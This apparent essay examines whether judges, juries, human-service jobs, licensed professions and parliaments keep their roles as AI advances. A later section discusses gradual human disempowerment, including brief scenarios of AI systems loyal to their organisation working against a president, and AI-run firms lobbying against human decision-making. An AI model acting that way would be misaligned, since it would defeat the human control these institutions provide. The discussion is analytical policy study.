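Some people would go further than Article 22 and give everyone a right to have a human decide their case. The law professor Aziz Huq argues against this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate across the population, protect people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, make the state treat them as individuals, or prevent harm to others. He concludes that none of these aims justifies the right, because human decision-makers often serve them badly and well-designed machines could sometimes serve them better. Chen and colleagues quote his view that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

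Huq is persuasive about accuracy. A prisoner who stays in jail because a judge overestimated the risk of releasing him gains little from the judge being human. The argument from accountability is also weaker than it looks. American federal judges hold office for life, people can't normally sue them over their rulings, and Congress has removed only eight of them. Judges mostly answer for their decisions by giving reasons and facing appeals, and a legislature could require both of an AI system.

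Independence is a better argument for human judges. The state is a party to every criminal case and many civil ones. It appoints judges but can't directly change how they decide cases afterwards. If a justice ministry could update an AI judge, it could change how the system decided cases against the ministry. A private supplier would have the same power and might end up in court too. Freezing a model for several years or requiring agreement between systems from different companies could offer some protection. But an institution would have to choose the models and check them for tampering, and it would need much of the independence that judges have now.

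The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, the people who judge should also be liable to judgment. A judge who lets the police search cars without good reason could have their own car searched. An AI system would never face a search or a prison sentence, however well it understood them. This argument doesn't depend on AI being less capable than human judges, so progress in AI won't answer it directly. But it applies unevenly to real judges, few of whom will ever face eviction or deportation.

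These arguments are stronger for human judges in criminal cases, and in any case where the state is a party, than for a right to a human judge in every dispute over a camera. Posner would keep human judges even for the closest cases, where the decision is almost arbitrary. He said in his lecture that he would want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School.

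### Jurors and witnesses

A jury comes closer than a judge to the ideal that people should be judged by those who might one day be in their place. Jurors are there to make the state persuade a group of ordinary citizens before it punishes a fellow citizen. They usually have no legal skill, and this role doesn't depend on it. In England and the United States, they normally give no reasons for their verdict.

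A jury can also refuse to convict when the law seems to require a conviction. In 1670 a London jury would not convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead of unlawful assembly for a meeting in the street. The court fined the jurors and jailed those who would not pay, but a higher court freed them and established that judges can't punish jurors for their verdict. An AI system could also acquit people against the evidence, and the models that Katz and Zamir studied disregarded legal rules when told to decide according to justice. But its acquittal would reflect its instructions and training, so it would not show that twelve of the defendant's fellow citizens refused to punish him.

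Law students at the University of North Carolina held a mock robbery trial under an imaginary 2035 statute, with ChatGPT, Grok and Claude as the jury. The chatbots received a live transcript and then deliberated. According to Above the Law's *Law School Runs Mock Trial Before Jury Of AI Chatbots*, the exercise showed that AI jurors can reproduce biases from their designers and training data. Human jurors have biases too, and one mock trial can't show which are worse. Even an unbiased AI jury would lack what makes a jury different from a panel of experts.

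Courts also require more from witnesses than information. A witness who lies under oath can go to prison for perjury, which gives her testimony some credibility. She also has to face questions from the other side. An AI system that saw the same events on camera might describe them more accurately, but it would risk nothing by being wrong.

Courts already deal with machines that produce evidence, and they often look for a person to question. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not prove a substance was cocaine with a laboratory's certificate alone, because the defendant had a right to cross-examine the analyst. For AI, the best substitute for cross-examination may be to let the other side test the system with different inputs. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published for comment a draft rule that would require proof that machine-generated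 evidence is reliable when it is offered without an expert, much as courts require for expert evidence.

An oath therefore still makes sense for people who testify about what they saw or did, while an AI system is more like an instrument. This distinction is harder to apply when an AI agent negotiated a contract on its own and is the only "witness" to what the parties said. A court could examine the agent's records and test it, but nobody could charge it with perjury if it had misled everyone.

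### Cost, delay and the luck of the draw

People who argue for human courts often assume that people can get a hearing in one. The tenant with the £900 deposit may have to wait many months, and a lawyer could cost her more than she hopes to recover. In many courts only a licensed lawyer may speak for her, which keeps fees up. If she gives up, her landlord keeps the money without a judge hearing the case, so her choice may be between an AI judge and no judge.

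The result can also depend on which judge she gets. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) used data on 112,312 American civil cases and found that the works a judge cited early in their career helped predict how they would later rule. Differences between the cases can't easily explain this, because courts had assigned them to judges at random. A single AI system would remove this kind of luck if it decided similar cases the same way. But if it misread a law, it would do so in every case, whereas judges who disagree alert appeal courts to a problem.

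Delay threatens juries even without AI. In December 2025, with nearly 80,000 cases waiting in the Crown Courts of England and Wales, the British government proposed replacing the jury with a judge in many cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less. In the United States, defendants still have a legal right to a jury, but prosecutors and defence lawyers settle most cases between themselves. Only about 2% of federal criminal defendants went to trial in 2018, and most of the others pleaded guilty. If AI made trials cheaper by sorting evidence or preparing transcripts, more defendants might have a jury.

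For small civil claims, a reasonable compromise would be to let an AI system decide first and give the loser a right to a new hearing before a human judge. If a court receives 10,000 such claims a year and its judges can hear 2,000, this works as long as no more than one in five claims leads to a new hearing. A fee would discourage weak requests, but it would also discourage people with little money, so the court would have to waive it for them. Judges would need to decide some of these cases without first seeing the AI's ruling. Otherwise they might only confirm it, and younger judges would get little practice in deciding cases themselves.

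## Occupations that customers or the law reserve for people

Judges and clergy are a small part of the workforce, but the preference for a human and the legal requirements that help protect their roles also protect more ordinary jobs. Diners may want a waiter even if a tablet can take the order, and the law requires pilots on airliners that mostly fly themselves. How many such jobs last depends on how much extra people will pay for a human and how long legislators keep requiring one.

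### From cheap goods to human service

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that automation will move spending towards the "relational sector", the goods and services that customers value partly because a person provides them. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he named the sector as a likely source of scarcity in an automated economy, since the supply of humans is limited.

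Imas argues that AI makes commodities, products whose value doesn't depend on who made them, cheaper, so people's incomes buy more. But as people get richer, they don't spend proportionally more on everything. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and under 2% do now, because people can only eat so much and spent their extra income on other things. Imas expects the extra income from AI to go increasingly to the relational sector. Human services will also become more expensive relative to commodities, since automating them would remove part of what customers are paying for, and this could further raise their share of spending.

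Good evidence supports the middle step of this argument, that people spend more of their money on services as they get richer. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts in spending and employment between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) finds that household demand for services rises with income more steeply than the service sector's share of the economy suggests.

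These findings show that richer people buy more services, but not that they want a human to provide them. Services include streaming subscriptions, and even parents who pay for a private school may mainly want better teaching and might switch to an AI tutor that taught better.

Imas explains why people would want the human by drawing on the philosopher René Girard, who thought people desire things partly because others want them. In an experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, participants would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some people, chosen at random, could not have it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much AI had supposedly contributed. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to that of AI-generated ones. Imas thinks bidders assumed an AI system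 could always make another.

This experiment supports the idea that human work seems more exclusive. It is weaker evidence about most jobs on his list, because exclusivity is not usually why patients want a nurse.

### How large could the relational sector get?

Economists measure how demand responds to income with the income elasticity. If it is 1.5, a 1% rise in income raises spending on the good by about 1.5%. With a constant elasticity and constant relative prices,

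new share of spending = old share × (growth in income)^(elasticity − 1).

If the relational sector starts with 10% of spending and has an income elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold rise in incomes raises its share to 10% × 10^0.5, or about 32%.

This can't continue indefinitely. Once income has risen about 44-fold, the formula gives the relational sector two-thirds of spending, and beyond that point people would have to spend less on everything else as they got richer. After a hundredfold rise, the sector would take all spending, leaving nothing for food or housing. The elasticity would therefore have to fall towards 1.

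The assumption of constant relative prices is also unrealistic. At those prices, customers in the tenfold example would want about 32 times as much therapy, teaching and table service as before, but there would not be 32 times as many people to provide it. Prices would rise, and some customers would turn to machines.

The economist Philip Trammell examines the limits more closely in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He first shows how even a mild taste for human work could keep wages high as a share of national income. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

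10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can, but each extra machine-made good adds less than the last. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit adds, human-made goods take 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

Trammell doubts that this will happen. Other things, such as natural beaches, also stay scarce, and rivals may keep increasing their spending on weapons or marketing. Enjoying a human service also takes time that people could spend on something else. Somebody who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if it is free.

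Trammell also made a historical objection in a comment on Imas's essay. The rich have probably outspent the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and society is now hundreds of times richer, yet performers receive a tiny share of total spending. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP. Trammell thinks performers' share is so small mostly because people kept inventing other things to buy.

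Imas's relational sector covers much more than performance and, by his estimate, employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. But much of what those people now sell is skill. Imas makes a good case that demand for human company and attention will grow. He doesn't claim that this growth will keep labour's share of the whole economy from falling, and Trammell gives strong reasons to expect that it won't.

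### Pianists, waiters and chess players

Some jobs have survived the invention of machines that could do them. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group think tank, collects examples in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists. The United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. But one reader pointed out that the population has grown faster, so the number of musicians per person has roughly halved since 1900.

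Ozimek's restaurant example is better. In 2013 Chili's began giving diners tablets for ordering and paying, and thousands of restaurants now have them, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Olive Garden provides both a tablet and a waiter, which suggests that customers value something the waiter does besides taking the order.

He also mentions 67,500 surviving travel agents, but Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* reports that employment in the trade is more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents have moved towards luxury and complicated trips, and their weekly earnings have risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. Cashiers are also a poor example, because self-checkout makes customers do the scanning, and people who avoid it may dislike the chore rather than prefer dealing with a person.

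Ozimek accepts that customers can choose a cheaper or better product over the human touch. Musicians who accompanied silent films campaigned against "canned music" when sound films arrived, but they still lost their jobs in cinemas.

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons people might still have work if machines were better at every useful task. The first is comparative advantage. Machines doing one task can't do another at the same time, so it could be efficient to leave people the work at which they are least far behind, though this doesn't guarantee a wage anyone could live on. People may also prefer that a human do the work, or believe that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, even if a machine would decide better.

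Susskind separates several kinds of preference for human work. Chess has become more popular since a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because spectators want to see what people can achieve. A dying patient may want someone who feels her distress and doesn't just recognise it. He warns that such preferences are rarely absolute, and few patients seem likely to choose a human diagnosis if a machine's were far more accurate. Chess players seem safer than doctors, because a stronger machine doesn't show spectators what people can achieve, though professional chess employs very few people.

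### Jobs that are not worth automating

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues that some jobs may survive because computing power has better uses than doing them. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing power. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless it gets more of that work or pays ever more for it. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, and he suggests hospitality, crafts and customer support as examples. He concludes that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans.

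Pay in these jobs would have a ceiling. If replicating an hour of a waiter's work takes $40 of computing power, no restaurant will pay a waiter more than $40 an hour. The ceiling does not rise as the economy grows, so wages shrink toward zero as a share of income. Restrepo cites estimates that all human brains together perform fewer than 10^28 operations a second, while computers might eventually perform 10^54.

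Restrepo argues that total wages would still be higher than before AI, because people could otherwise form a separate economy without it and earn what they used to. He acknowledged in an earlier draft that this argument fails if the AI economy takes up a finite resource that human workers also need. Land could be one. He also expects work to lose some of its meaning. Today the economy would collapse if half the workforce stayed at home, but in his model nobody would notice. "Work gave people the sense that they would be missed," he writes, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (2026).

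Restrepo and Imas disagree most about whether computing power can make up for the lack of a human. Restrepo thinks it can, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Few parents would, but Restrepo's assumption is less convincing for restaurant service. A diner who wants to be served by a person can't get that from a machine at any price, so the $40 ceiling would not apply to her waiter.

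### Will customers pay extra?

Experiments with real money give the relational sector less support than people's stated opinions do. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants designed simple computer games with help from an AI coding agent, while another AI model designed games without human input. Other participants said how much they would pay to play each game rather than a basic version. In the first of three studies (1,025 participants in total), they offered on average 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Games by professionals in creative industries also did worse than the AI's.

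Revealing a game's designer to players made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

People may overestimate their own loyalty to human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 participants a short story labeled as either human-written or AI-written. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower but would pay just as much to finish it, even though 40% of participants said they would pay less, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). For music, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* that listeners' preferences shifted once they learned a song's origin.

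All these experiments concern things that customers can enjoy without meeting the maker. The games cost less than a dollar and lasted about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the preference might be stronger if producers and customers knew each other. The results are discouraging for game designers, but they are weak evidence of how much a lonely patient would pay for a nurse's company.

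A preference for humans helps workers only if customers can recognise human work. When players didn't know who had designed a game, they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-made and the human ones 58%. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were human-made. The median score was 60%. Respondents were more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third had an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made.

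These respondents chose to take a test on a blog, so they don't represent the public, but they probably thought harder about the question than most shoppers would. Sellers of convincing imitations could therefore collect the extra money that customers intend to pay human artists, unless a trustworthy body certifies which works were made by people. Passing off a machine as a human waiter is much harder, at least until robots improve.

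Tastes could also change. Someone who has had a patient AI tutor since age five may find human teachers slow and moody. Younger adults already rate AI's spiritual advice more highly than older ones do, though they may change their minds as they age. But human service could become more fashionable as it becomes rarer, and nobody has a good way to predict which effect will be larger.

The greatest difficulty may be that the people who want human service can't afford it. Imas limits his argument to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change, and worries about poorer countries that depend on producing commodities. Even in a rich country, the gains from AI may go to a small number of owners. If the richest 1% of adults were to employ half of all adults full-time, each would need about 50 employees. Some might manage it, but owners have limited time to use personal services such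 as tutoring and massage.

Ozimek would redistribute income so that more people can buy human services, and would subsidise low wages. He considers sharing the gains a political problem rather than an economic one. That is reasonable if AI makes the country much richer, but the jobs would then depend on policies that voters or politicians may reject.

### Five ways the law requires a person

Some jobs would survive even if no customer cared who did them, because the law requires a human. In *Human-by-Law* (2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes five kinds of requirement. They differ in how easily an employer could comply with fewer people.

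| What the law settles | Rinehart's example | Could one person cover more work? |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Surveyors in North Carolina need a licence | Yes, if a licence holder may supervise many machines |
| Who must be present | American freight trains need a crew of two | No, because the rule fixes the number |
| Who decides | A doctor must make the final diagnosis, even if AI has summarised the evidence | Yes, by approving recommendations quickly |
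| Who controls the machine | A commercial airliner needs a pilot and copilot | Not unless the law lets a remote pilot watch several aircraft |
| Who is responsible | Company officers must certify regulatory filings | Yes, because one officer can sign for any amount of work |

About a fifth of jobs require some formal certification. Licensing can stop a new technology even when a human is using it. For example, a federal court upheld North Carolina's restriction on a drone operator who had no surveyor's licence, because his maps and models counted as surveying.

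States are adding requirements too. Rhode Island makes grocery shops keep at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in use. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement.

He probably overstates how protected lawyers are. He writes that a superintelligent lawyer is of little use if a human lawyer has to file the motion, but Americans can usually file motions in their own cases. An AI system could write everything for a woman who represents herself, though licensing rules would stop it from appearing in court for her.

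### How long the requirements might last

Licence holders have a lot to lose from repeal and will organise against it, while each customer would save only a little. A rule can therefore last long after its original purpose has faded. Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1951 and did not lift the ban statewide until 2023, when drivers in nearly every other state had been filling their own tanks for decades.

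Rules that require a person for safety reasons will be harder to defend once machines have better safety records than people. A second crew member on a freight train is difficult to justify if trains without one crash no more often. Rules that require someone to be responsible are more secure, because even a more capable machine can't lose a licence or go to prison. Silicon Continent makes this point about accountants, who sign audits that banks and regulators rely on and carry the legal risk. Official American projections show the number of accountants and auditors growing by 5% through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6%. These forecasts may well underestimate the effect of AI, but the difference between the two jobs is what we would expect if legal responsibility protects accountants.

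Legislators could eventually create ways to hold AI systems responsible. The registries, professional licences and courts used to hold people responsible took centuries to build, and AI has no equivalents yet. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would be a small step towards this, but some states have laws that deny AI legal personhood.

Competition between jurisdictions matters most where the work can move. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Liberia, partly to escape stricter crewing rules at home. An American railway can't move its track to Europe, but it can cite European countries' move to one-person crews and ask for the same. Services delivered over the internet are more exposed to this competition. A patient could consult a foreign AI doctor on her phone, though a pharmacy at home might refuse the prescription. Licensing therefore holds best where local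 authorities control something the customer still needs, such as drugs, courtrooms or the land register.

Employers may also comply in name only. In 2023 ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that a computer system had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A law that requires a human decision does little for patients if the doctor spends about a second on each claim.

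Requiring a person to sign off on an AI system's work does little to preserve employment. Suppose a pharmacist needs five minutes to check a prescription properly but ten seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation. One pharmacist could then sign for as many prescriptions as thirty used to check, so the role would still be reserved for people but with a thirtieth of the jobs.

A legislature could prevent this by limiting how many cases each reviewer may handle. But the extra reviewers would cost money, and if their checks rarely found a mistake, patients and insurers would have good reason to ask for the rule's repeal.

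## Whether a surviving institution keeps its power

Parliaments, courts and professions could outlast transformative AI but no longer make the decisions. The British Crown has survived in this way. It keeps its ceremonies, and every act of Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and other people decide what the law says. A pharmacist who signs whatever a machine recommends would be in much the same position.

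### The Queen and the Cabinet

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided old constitutions into two parts. The dignified parts "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and the efficient parts govern. In his day Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient one. A century earlier the Crown could still genuinely choose ministers, though no longer policy, but by the 1860s Parliament almost always decided who would lead the government. The most powerful body in the state was the Cabinet, a committee of ministers that met in secret and normally kept no minutes. Bagehot claimed that a London cab driver would probably never have heard of Downing Street.

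He thought the dignified parts were useful because a government has to win people's loyalty before it can use it, and the monarchy won it on the Cabinet's behalf. He wrote that the dignified parts "raise the army, though they do not win the battle". Much of his explanation rested on contempt for uneducated people, who he thought needed theatre. But he also thought that even the cleverest people act mostly from habit, and so obey an old institution more readily than a new one.

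If he was right about habit, a government that left its decisions to AI would have good reason to keep a human parliament, because people would more readily obey laws that parliament had passed. Busy debates and well-attended ceremonies would then be weak evidence that its members were deciding anything.

The English monarchy shows that an institution's form can outlast its power, but not that power can disappear unnoticed. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II fled abroad when William of Orange invaded in 1688. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two.

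### What Kerr's count leaves out

People who expect institutions to last often point to universities. According to Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal*, former University of California president Clark Kerr counted 75 Western institutions that had survived intact since before 1520, 60 of them universities. Other versions of his count give about 85 institutions and 70 universities, nearly the same proportion.

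The count includes only survivors, which can make universities look more durable than they are. Sixty survivors would be a remarkable record if 70 universities had existed in 1520, but a poor one if there had been 600. The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that only one in five American colleges founded before the Civil War survived. Later historians have put the failure rate lower, partly because earlier counts included colleges that never opened. Even so, the survival of Harvard and Yale is a poor guide to a young college's chances.

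Kerr was also mostly counting organisations. He counted Oxford and Bologna separately but left out marriage and contract, which are far older. Higher education could survive as an institution even if most of today's universities closed, and many universities could stay open after students had started learning elsewhere.

A university's age is also a poor guide to what it does. Cristina González recounts that Kerr himself described universities as declining in the early modern period and reviving in nineteenth-century Germany, when they took up research. Universities survived in the meantime, but much of what we would now call scientific research happened elsewhere. When the Royal Society of London formed in the seventeenth century, perhaps less than a quarter of its members had ties to a university, according to Good Science Project's *Unbundling the University, Part 3*.

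An institution that loses part of its work can regain it, as universities did when they later became central to science. Having survived may even help, because the institution's buildings, money and respected name are still available for new uses. But the German reformers who brought research into universities could find scholars to do it, whereas a parliament that tried to resume lawmaking after fifty years of AI-made law might have no members who knew how.

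### When institutions no longer need people

The Crown lost its power to other people, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that humanity as a whole could lose its power through what they call gradual disempowerment. This could happen just because companies, ministries and households keep choosing AI that does each job better or more cheaply, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

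The argument starts with why institutions serve people now. One reason is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. Another is that institutions need people. A company needs staff who turn up and customers who can pay. A state needs taxes, soldiers and officials willing to carry out its orders, so even a dictator has to keep many people fed, healthy and reasonably cooperative. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit attributes most of the fit between civilisation and human interests to people being useful.

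AI could remove much of this need. Suppose a government that cares only about revenue collects 80 in tax from people and 20 from AI companies. It is considering a project that would cut people's earnings by 5% and raise the companies' profits by 10%. The government would lose 4 in tax from people and gain 2 from the companies, so it refuses. Twenty years later, people pay 20 and AI companies pay 280. The government would now lose 1 and gain 28 from the same project, so it approves it, even though its motives haven't changed.

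Voters could still punish a government that did this, but Kulveit and his co-authors expect explicit controls such as voting to weaken too. People without wages have less say over what companies produce. AI systems come to write most news, stories and political arguments. In the past, a culture that left its members too ill or unhappy to work lost ground to its rivals, but that check disappears once machines do the work. The state can also use machines to replace soldiers and police officers, who have sometimes brought down governments by refusing to fire on crowds.

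Changes in the economy, culture and the state would then reinforce each other. Companies run by AI could spend their profits on lobbying and on media that present human decision-making as slow and dangerous. Voters who accepted this would elect politicians who handed over more decisions to AI, and those politicians would loosen the rules on AI companies. If this cycle repeated enough times, people might be unable to reverse it even though they still voted and owned shares.

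### Owners, voters and the people at the top

The premise about need is plausible but probably too strong. Rich countries spend a great deal on retired people, whose labour they no longer need, though this is an imperfect counterexample because pensioners vote and have working children who care what happens to them. Oil-producing states are a closer parallel, since a government funded by oil needs little tax from its citizens. Many of these governments are autocratic, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in the army, and no country has yet been able to do without its people altogether.

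The researcher Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. Because people would have nearly all the money, they would also decide which films and ideas found buyers.

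Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered, correctly, that this is already true. But a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, as a defender of the paper pointed out, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit also mentioned Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the King's name even though the King can't decide how to spend it. Human owners might similarly receive income on paper but have little control over it.

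In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author admitted knowing very little about what the companies they held shares in were doing. A critic replied that companies nevertheless work largely for their shareholders' benefit. Both can be right, because people can benefit from an institution without controlling it. The critic also asked why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop spending on AI projects while people went hungry. The co-author expected trouble to begin when AI systems gain rights of their own, such as the right to own property. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would not give AI systems such rights.

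Davidson's strongest objection is that the argument doesn't show how everyone would lose power. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, he would expect a small group of capital owners, executives and officials to gain control of nearly everything. The leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming, and these leaders would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that, if developers have learned to give AI the goals they intend, disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

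Kulveit doubts that leaders control large organisations to this extent. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation, and that its AI systems might be loyal to the organisation too. But a president who found that the government's AI was working against her would have a strong motive to change it, and it is unclear why she would always fail. The argument is therefore weakest where it moves from people being less useful to nobody having power.

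This dispute matters less than it might seem for predicting whether parliament will keep its power. A vote in parliament is worth no more if twelve executives control the assembly than if software does. The dispute matters more for deciding how to respond. If executives are in control, people could try to prosecute them, tax them or break up their companies, which are familiar tasks.

### Would people let it happen?

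Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to respond, with help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out resistance almost entirely. They describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but not how a loss might provoke people to organise against it. He points to the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI.

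These cases support Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but they give less reason to expect that resistance will succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often brief. The writers had more success, but they could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike puts no pressure on an employer that can do without its workers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers still need people's labour, but at that stage the losses may look too small to be worth a fight.

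Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). Any individual would be helpless if the rest of society combined against her, he noted, yet this hardly ever happens to anyone but criminals. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would combine against humans either, and expects "checks and balances forever". This is a good argument against AI systems conspiring worldwide, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require them to conspire.

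His other question, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?", is harder to answer. Nobody planned the industrial revolution or chose the direction of popular culture, so people may have less control to lose than the argument suggests. The reply must be that even economies and states that nobody controlled had to keep most people alive and able to work. If AI ends that requirement, people will need deliberate control more than before.

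Davidson asks whether losing control would be bad if AI systems made better decisions and aimed to serve people's interests. As with AI-made laws, even people who judge institutions only by their results have reason to keep the ability to take back control.

### Do today's systems damage institutions?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI worked exactly as advertised. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Hartzog and Silbey are more concerned with what AI does to the people who work in institutions now. They think civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press last because they can adapt while remaining legitimate, and that this ability depends on everyday dealings between the people inside them. A junior reporter, for example, learns what counts as a reliable source partly by arguing with her editor.

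Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems harm institutions through their affordances, meaning the uses that their design makes easy. The systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people. If a reporter lets a chatbot check her sources, she may never learn to do it. Her editors may accept its summary of a story before anyone questions it, and colleagues who used to ask each other for advice may stop talking. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

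Experience with older automation supports the worry about lost expertise, but not the prediction that institutions will collapse as a result. Aviation survived, and its regulator responded to the problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their skills. Courts could do the same for judges, but this is easier in aviation, where a crash exposes a loss of skill that might go unnoticed for years in a newspaper or a law faculty.

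The evidence on whether AI cuts discussion short and isolates people is mixed. The Habermas Machine left room for disagreement by inviting participants to object to its drafts. But they never spoke to each other, which is the kind of isolation that Hartzog and Silbey fear.

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers, whereas institutions also shape how people use it. A university can ban chatbots from first-year seminars, and a newspaper can require two people to approve a story. But refusing AI altogether is also risky. A court with a three-year backlog may lose its cases to private arbitrators who use AI, and its judges' expertise will then be of little use to the people who have left.

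Hartzog and Silbey's claim is about the design of current systems, so better design could answer some of it. For example, a research tool could show a judge the best argument on each side before offering a conclusion. But some of the harm comes from convenience, which increases with every new model. The more reliably a system answers a trainee's questions, the less reason she has to work out the answers herself. Progress in AI may therefore worsen the loss of expertise even as it reduces mistakes.

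### Rebuilding everything, but slowly

In his July 2026 talk, Cowen said that people will in essence have to rebuild all institutions, which he called the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He expects institutions to change rather than die, and compared the process to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until nobody can say whether it is the same ship. As an early example, he mentioned a job advertisement for one person who would use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank.

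He is optimistic about AI overall but unsure how well the rebuilding will go. He said that Buffalo, New York, has beautiful buildings from before 1940 but mostly parking structures and ugly banks from after the Second World War, even though Americans were rich and good at building things. He would also "run away screaming" if the country had to rewrite its constitution today. These doubts make his earlier confidence in permanent checks and balances harder to sustain, because courts and legislatures are among the institutions that people would have to rebuild.

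Cowen disagrees with acquaintances at Anthropic who expect these changes within a year or two. The United States took about 40 years to distribute electricity optimally. He doesn't think AI will take that long, but he expects people to slow it down, even where the technology is ready.

Factories had to change before they gained much from electricity. Many owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the building alone. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole floor. A court that uses AI to type up the same forms faster is like a factory that has only replaced its steam engine.

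AI can spread faster than electric motors did in some ways, because most of its users already have a phone and an internet connection, and AI can help with its own installation. But Cowen is probably right about institutions that can change only when many people agree. A constitutional amendment still needs votes, and a church council may meet once in a generation. A new company doesn't have this constraint, and its founders can build it around AI from the first day.

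This difference in speed could itself shift power. Suppose a ministry automates its work in two years, while the parliament that supervises it needs thirty years to change its procedures. Members of parliament would be supervising a process they no longer understood, using questions and hearings designed for human officials. Parliament would move much closer to Bagehot's dignified part, even though nobody had decided to make it ceremonial.

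### One plague, two outcomes

Institutions in different countries may also respond to AI in opposite ways. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population, and the shortage of workers pushed up wages. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold pay down, and serfdom grew stronger. In the west, where lords didn't do this, workers gained power and feudalism weakened. Acemoglu and Robinson call such a shock a critical juncture, because it can turn a small difference between institutions into a large one.

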